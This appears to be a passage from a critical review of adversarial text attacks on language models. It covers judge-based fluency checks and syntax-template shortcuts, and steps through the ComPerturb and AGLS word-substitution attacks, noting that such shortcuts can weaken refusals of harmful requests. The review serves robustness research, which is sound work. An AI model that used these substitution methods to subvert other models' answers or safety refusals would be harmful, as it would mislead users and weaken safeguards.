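On three of the four datasets, GPT-4o fully understood fewer than 40% of the texts, and the other four attacks scored even lower, down to 9.7% on AG News. On Yelp, almost all the texts kept their label but most were hard to understand, the reverse of CLARE's results. In one restaurant review, LBA changed "top notch" to "top buttocks". A reader can still tell the customer was happy but would hardly believe a person chose those words.

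Perplexity can also be misleading when compared across datasets. LBA's Yelp texts had an average perplexity of 105, about half that of its short film reviews, yet GPT-4o fully understood a smaller share of them. The Yelp reviews average 152 words and the short film reviews 20, so length probably explains much of the difference in perplexity. A longer review also has more places where a substitution could cause confusion.

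Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the original texts GPT-4o fully understood. Without that baseline, it's unclear how much of the 84.5% shortfall on AG News comes from the attack and how much from short news reports that assume background knowledge. Understanding is also an imperfect measure of fluency, because "They dine fish" is easy to understand but ungrammatical.

The judge may also make the same mistakes as the victim model. In another experiment, LBA fooled a version of GPT-4o on 71.7% of the short film reviews and 50.7% of the Yelp reviews. If an altered text fools both BERT and the judge, the evaluation counts it as invalid even though people would still give it the original label. The estimates of label preservation may therefore be too low.

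A small human check gave similar results for the labels. Ten volunteers labelled 50 of LBA's texts from each of two datasets, and chose the original label 70.4% of the time for short film reviews and 90.6% for IMDB. GPT-4o chose it 66.2% and 91.9% of the time, but for texts made with fewer queries, so the comparison is only approximate. The volunteers did not rate how well they understood the texts, so the low shares in the last column have not been checked against human ratings.

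Other studies suggest that such judges are useful but imperfect. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a judge based on Qwen3.5 rated the grammar and sense of 100 generated outputs. Its verdicts matched human ones 80.9% of the time but matched those of another judge, GPT-5.4, only 73.4% of the time, so the choice of judge can noticeably change a result.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a judge on whether the altered text in 150 adversarial examples still meant the same as the original. The judge agreed with each of two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.680 between the judge and one annotator, 0.639 between the judge and the other, and 0.634 between the two annotators.

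That result may not carry over to other attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of harmful content can do well on ordinary data but fail on the outputs of attacks, which are often distorted. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites several studies in which superficial changes to a text or prompt altered a judge's verdict. Both give reason to compare a judge's verdicts with human ones on texts from the attack under study, although neither work is about fluency. This comparison is especially important if the attack uses the same judge to select its outputs.

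### What to report about an attack

A high success rate and a low perplexity are compatible with an attack that mostly produces invalid texts. To let readers judge the attack, a report should state:

- how many texts the attack was tried on, how often the victim model's answer became wrong, and what constraints and query limit applied;
- how often people give a random sample of the successful outputs their original label, when they read each whole text without seeing the original or its label, and how often they do so for unaltered texts;
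- the success rate multiplied by the share of valid outputs, with a margin of error;
- how many people rated each text and how far they agreed;
- the fluency scores of the altered texts and their originals, with the lengths of both and the name of the language model that produced the scores;
- the grammatical errors that the attack added, counted separately from those it removed;
- any of these measures that the attack itself used to choose its outputs;
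- for a language-model judge, its exact version, its instructions and its agreement with people on the same kind of altered text.

It should also print some outputs chosen at random, because hand-picked examples tend to be the ones that read well.

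## How do large language models respond when the syntax stays and the words change?

A large language model can fail in two ways when someone changes the words of a prompt but keeps its syntax. It can change its answer even though the meaning is the same, for instance by answering "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but "Texas" to "Whereabouts is Paris situated?". It can also give the same answer when the new prompt is nonsense, such as "France" in response to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

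Only the first failure involves an adversarial text, because in the second the original answer is no longer correct. The attack success rate does not measure the second failure. A model that answered "France" to every prompt containing "Paris" would never err under attack on the question about Paris, but it would also answer "France" when someone asked what people eat in Paris. Training a model to ignore changes in wording could reduce the first failure and make the second worse, so a model needs tests for both.

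### One sentence pattern for each kind of fact

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models learn to associate the syntax of a prompt with its subject. They describe syntax by syntactic templates, recurring sequences of part-of-speech tags, which can match even when the parse trees differ. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If this template occurs mostly in questions about countries, a model could learn to name a country whenever it meets the template. Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive in a domain, or subject area, d if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

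P(template | d) ≫ P(template).

To control what the models learned, Shaib and colleagues built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject to an object, such as Catalonia to Spain. The facts covered 17 relations, such as a place's country or a work's genre, and each relation had its own template. The model read each sentence up to the object and had to supply it. The table shows the wording for countries and three altered versions with the same tags.

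| Version | Words between the subject and the object |
|---|---|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" |
| Random words | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" |

A fifth version paraphrases the sentence with a different structure, and so keeps the meaning but not the template.

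Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned the open OLMo-2 models on this data and tested each fact in two settings. The in-domain setting uses the template that belongs to the fact's relation. The cross-domain setting uses another relation's template, so a fact about a country might appear in the sentence pattern for genres. A model that has simply memorized that Catalonia goes with Spain should be equally accurate in both settings, while one that relies on the template should be less accurate in the cross-domain setting.

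### The fine-tuned models

The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The first number in each cell is for the in-domain setting and the second is for the cross-domain setting.

| Version | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
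| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 percentage points when the template kept its exact wording but came from another relation. Larger models were no less affected. In-domain accuracy was almost the same for synonyms and antonyms, and Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. Paraphrases lowered accuracy even though they keep the meaning, which is the first of the two failures, but the larger models did better on them.

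The random-word results don't fit the example about Paris. In-domain accuracy dropped to between 0.13 and 0.24, so the models usually failed to give the original answer once the sentence was nonsense. Zewe writes in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. In this experiment, that could be true only of the antonym versions.

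These results also cast doubt on the explanation. The random words have the same tags as the original words, so a model that relied on the tags should still do better in-domain than cross-domain. None of the three models did, so the tags alone were not enough to elicit the answer.

One possible reason is that the antonym version keeps some of the training sentence's words as well as its tags. It has "is", "to", "a" and "with" in the same positions, while the random version shares only "to". A model could be recognizing these small words and their positions. The antonyms also don't fully reverse the meaning. "Lack" is roughly the opposite of "have", and "detachment" of "association", so the two changes partly cancel out. A place that lacks a detachment with Spain is still connected to it, so giving the same answer is hardly a mistake.

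The training encouraged the models to rely on sentence patterns. Shaib and colleagues wrote neutral sentences that stated only that two things were associated, so that the words would not reveal the relation and the sentence pattern would be the main clue to which fact the model should supply. When the 7B model saw Catalonia in the pattern for "instance of", the relation between a thing and its type, it answered "province" instead of "Spain". That counts as an error, although it is a reasonable answer for the relation that the pattern had signalled in training. The sentence also ended in "with its corresponding", after which "province" is grammatical and "Spain" is not. The experiment shows that models can learn to use sentence patterns as clues, but it doesn't show how often they do so when the words also identify the task.

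### Models with ordinary training

To test models they had not fine-tuned themselves, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection of training data with examples from many datasets in fixed prompt wordings. Two of the datasets were Sentiment140, where the task is to identify the sentiment of tweets, and E-SNLI, where the task is to identify how two sentences are logically related. The models were OLMo-2-7B, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

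Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which prompts the commercial models were trained on, so the experimenters infer the domains from the models' answers. If a model answers correctly for a tweet with wordings 1, 2 and 4 but not with 3 and 5, the first three count as in-domain for that tweet and the other two as cross-domain. The experimenters then replace words in all five wordings and compare the two groups. The next table shows in-domain accuracy followed by cross-domain accuracy.

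| Dataset | Model | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140 | OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| Sentiment140 | Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| Sentiment140 | GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| Sentiment140 | GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
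| E-SNLI | OLMo-2-7B | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| E-SNLI | Llama-4-Maverick | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| E-SNLI | GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.41 | 0.63 → 0.50 | 0.16 → 0.06 |
| E-SNLI | GPT-4o | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.21 |

OLMo-2-7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were all 15 to 56 points less accurate cross-domain than in-domain on both datasets when tested with synonyms. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that large, fully trained models also rely on the link between syntax and domain. They treat Llama-4-Maverick as an exception that has memorized the answers, because its accuracy hardly changed between the two settings. That is true on E-SNLI, but on Sentiment140 its accuracy fell by 45 points with antonyms and 27 with random words, and rose by 17 with paraphrases.

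Part of the cross-domain drop may come from how the test sorts the wordings. Suppose a model answers correctly with a clear wording but not with a vague one. The test then labels the clear wording in-domain and the vague one cross-domain. Replacing words with synonyms doesn't change which one is clearer, so accuracy will differ between the groups even if the model has learned no link between syntax and subject. The test also leaves out every example that a model got right with all the wordings. It would be fairer to sort the wordings by how often they occur in the training data, which is possible for OLMo-2 because its data is public.

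Shaib and colleagues expect a model that relies on syntax to do well in-domain with antonyms and random words, and a model that relies on particular words to do well only with the exact wording and synonyms. On Sentiment140, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with synonyms, 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words. By their criteria, this looks more like reliance on words.

The samples also seem to have been very small. On Sentiment140, Llama-4-Maverick's in-domain scores are all multiples of one sixth and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth, to two decimal places, which fits groups of six and nine prompts. GPT-4o's scores fit groups of 16 and 14. If the groups were that small, one different answer would change Llama-4-Maverick's in-domain accuracy by 17 points, and most of the differences on this dataset could be due to chance.

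GPT-4o scored 0.89 on E-SNLI with random words but only 0.44 with synonyms. It is hard to see why nonsense would help, so the scoring method may be responsible for what looks like a clear case of the second failure. The method searches the model's reply for the correct label, so a confused reply that mentions all three labels could count as correct.

A correct label isn't always a failure here, because the experimenters changed only the instruction and left the tweet intact. The antonym prompts also still listed the possible labels. One prompt contained a cheerful tweet, the question "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" and the options "positive, negative, neutral". GPT-4o-mini replied that the attitude was positive. This answer ignores "not", but it is a sensible guess at what the user meant to ask. Replacing the words of the instruction removes less of the prompt's meaning than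 the substitutions that produced "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

Shaib and colleagues cannot confirm that GPT-4o or Llama-4-Maverick was trained on FlanV2, so they call their results for these models speculative. They also acknowledge that they tested no reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Besides the losses in accuracy, they report that learned associations between syntax and domain can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

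### Changing one part of a prompt

Other experiments test for the first failure by changing a prompt's wording while trying to keep its meaning. A prompt often has several parts, and some matter more than others. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced PromptAnatomy, a method in which a language model sorts each sentence of a prompt into one of five parts: the role the model should play, the directive (the task itself), additional information, the output format, and examples.

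A companion attack, ComPerturb, then changes one part at a time. It can replace words with synonyms, rewrite a sentence, insert special characters, delete words or delete the whole part. Only synonym replacement leaves the syntax largely unchanged. Deleting the directive produced the highest rates, up to 100%, but failure is expected when the model is no longer given the task.

Zheng and colleagues tested five models on medical questions (PubMedQA), translations of medical texts (EMEA), a puzzle about password strength (Leetcode), and code generation. In a control group, the changes affected no meaningful part of the prompt. For GPT-4o, the table compares synonyms in the directive with synonyms in the control group. The last two columns cover only the prompts that passed a perplexity filter.

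| Dataset | Control | Directive | Control, filtered | Directive, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 43.5% | 52.0% | 45.0% | 57.4% |
| EMEA | 59.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Leetcode | 69.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 77.5% |
| Code generation | 43.5% | 47.0% | 60.0% | 62.5% |

The control rates are high because an attack on a medical question or a password puzzle counts as a success whenever the reply doesn't contain the correct answer, and the rate covers all the prompts, apparently including those the model already got wrong. With GPT-4o, 43% to 76% of unfiltered control cases counted as successes across the five kinds of change. An attack's effect is therefore better measured by how much its success rate differs from the control group's. Without the filter, synonyms in the directive raised the rate by an average of about 4 percentage points over the control.

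With the filter, the difference was about 7 points. The filter divides the altered prompt's perplexity by the original's and keeps the 20% of prompts with the highest ratio. If the original has a perplexity of 40, an altered version with 80 is more likely to pass than one with 44. Perplexity is a crude measure of fluency, but choosing the highest ratios will tend to favour odd prompts over natural ones, which works against the aim of keeping the prompt natural. Zheng and colleagues write in the abstract that the filter ensures linguistic plausibility, but in describing the method they say that it removes changes with little effect and that a high ratio indicates a greater disturbance of meaning.

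An ablation gave similar results. Averaged over the five models, the success rate was about 56% without either component of the method. Splitting the prompt into parts raised it by 9.2 points, a component that appears to be the filter raised it by 7.7, and the two together raised it by 15.4. The filter selects among altered prompts, so its contribution doesn't show that the models are more fragile. On code generation, the filter raised the success rate for synonyms from 43.5% to 60.0% even in the control group.

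Zheng and colleagues also conclude that changes to meaning, such as synonyms and rewritten sentences, do more harm than surface changes such as special characters. GPT-4o's results for the directive don't support this. Without the filter, special characters had a higher success rate than synonyms on all four datasets, by 0.5 to 4 points.

### An adaptive word-substitution attack

A 2025 attack applies the older method of word substitution to large language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, call it Adaptive Greedy Local Search, or AGLS. They designed it with prompt optimizers in mind, which are programs that rewrite a user's prompt before the model answers. AGLS differs from TextFooler mainly in how it controls similarity:

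1. It tags the words of a question and hides the verbs and plural nouns.
2. For each gap, BERT ranks possible words by their probability in the context.
3. At the end of each clause, the attack compares the new text so far with the original. If the similarity is below 0.80, it moves up BERT's list to a more likely word. If the similarity is above 0.80, it moves down the list to a less likely one.
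4. When it has filled all the gaps, it sends the question to the victim model.

The attack tries to move as far from the original as the threshold allows. Tags determine which words it replaces, but the published procedure doesn't require the new word to have the same tag, so the grammar depends on BERT.

The table gives the success rates for three of the nine models in the main experiment. The success rates here cover only the questions the model answered correctly before the attack. GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 47.5% to 15.0%, so the success rate was 1 − 15.0/47.5, or 68.4%. MathQA also contains maths problems, SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and StrategyQA tests general knowledge.

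| Model | GSM8K | MathQA | SQuAD | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90.9% | 28.9% | 37.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.5% | 17.1% | 42.9% | 24.6% |

The accuracies before the attack are surprisingly low for GSM8K because the prompt required the models to give the number without intermediate steps. Models solve these problems much less reliably that way, and an answer that is partly a guess can change for almost any reason. The results are therefore weak evidence about models that can write out their reasoning.

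These results may also rest on few questions. Zhang and colleagues report using 1,000 questions per dataset, but every accuracy in the main GSM8K results is a multiple of 2.5%, which is what 40 questions would give. In that case, the attack's 90.9% success rate against GPT-4 means that the model went from 11 correct answers to one. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on unaltered GSM8K questions ranged from 25% to 55% between runs, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to random sampling. Asking each unaltered question a second time would show how many correct answers disappear without any attack.

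Zhang and colleagues give one example of a successful change. In the original problem, Isabelle "works in a hotel and runs a bubble bath" for each customer. In the altered one, she "is employed in a hotel and prepares a bubble bath", and some "rooms" become "accommodations". The new wording is a little stiff, but the correct answer is still 400 millilitres. The example may not be typical, because a procedure that puts one BERT token in each gap couldn't turn "works" into "is employed".

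Other substitutions could change the answer. In a maths problem, the verb often determines the calculation, so replacing "buys" with "sells" or "finds" with "loses" turns an addition into a subtraction. The similarity threshold may not exclude these swaps, because sentence filters often miss antonyms. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high success rates on GSM8K to the sensitivity of numerical reasoning. Another possible explanation is that more of the altered maths problems have a new correct answer. People would have to solve a sample of them to find out.

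### Evidence from newer tests

Swapping names is a safer way to keep both the syntax and the answer of a maths problem, because the answer doesn't depend on what the people are called. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, changed names or number formats in 677 GSM8K problems and gave them to three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Depending on the model, the model's answer changed in 28.8% to 45.1% of the problems. Changing the number format had a larger effect than changing the names. These edits are much less likely than BERT's substitutions to alter the correct answer, so the experiment is stronger evidence of the first failure, though only for small models.

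Larger models can be sensitive too. *Brittlebench* (2026) tests altered prompts on six multiple-choice benchmarks and finds that commercial frontier models lose about as much accuracy as open-weight models. Its main measure counts only the most harmful change in each group, so the typical loss is smaller. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026), in its review of earlier work, lists synonyms among the small changes that can make large language models less accurate.

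Syntax can also cause errors when the problem itself is unchanged. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) does the reverse of a syntax-preserving attack by rewording maths problems that models got wrong so that their structure is more familiar. The models then solve some of them. Models also failed more often on problems with more complex syntax, although this pattern was weak on MultiArith, a dataset whose sentences are simple and uniform. These results fit the drop that Shaib and colleagues found with paraphrases, since in both cases an unfamiliar structure made a task harder.

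A model that relies too much on familiar sentence patterns in one task can give too little weight to syntax in another. In "the dog the cat chased", the cat does the chasing, but a reader who relies on what usually happens might reverse the roles. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compares plausible and implausible sentences with the same syntax, for example by having doctors deliver mail instead of prescribing. It finds that models often ignore syntax in favour of a plausible meaning. Reasoning models were more accurate, but their written reasoning still showed systematic errors, such as rejecting a correct answer because it seemed implausible.

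None of these studies repeats Shaib and colleagues' template experiment. A brief search of arXiv found no replication on models released in 2026 or on reasoning models.
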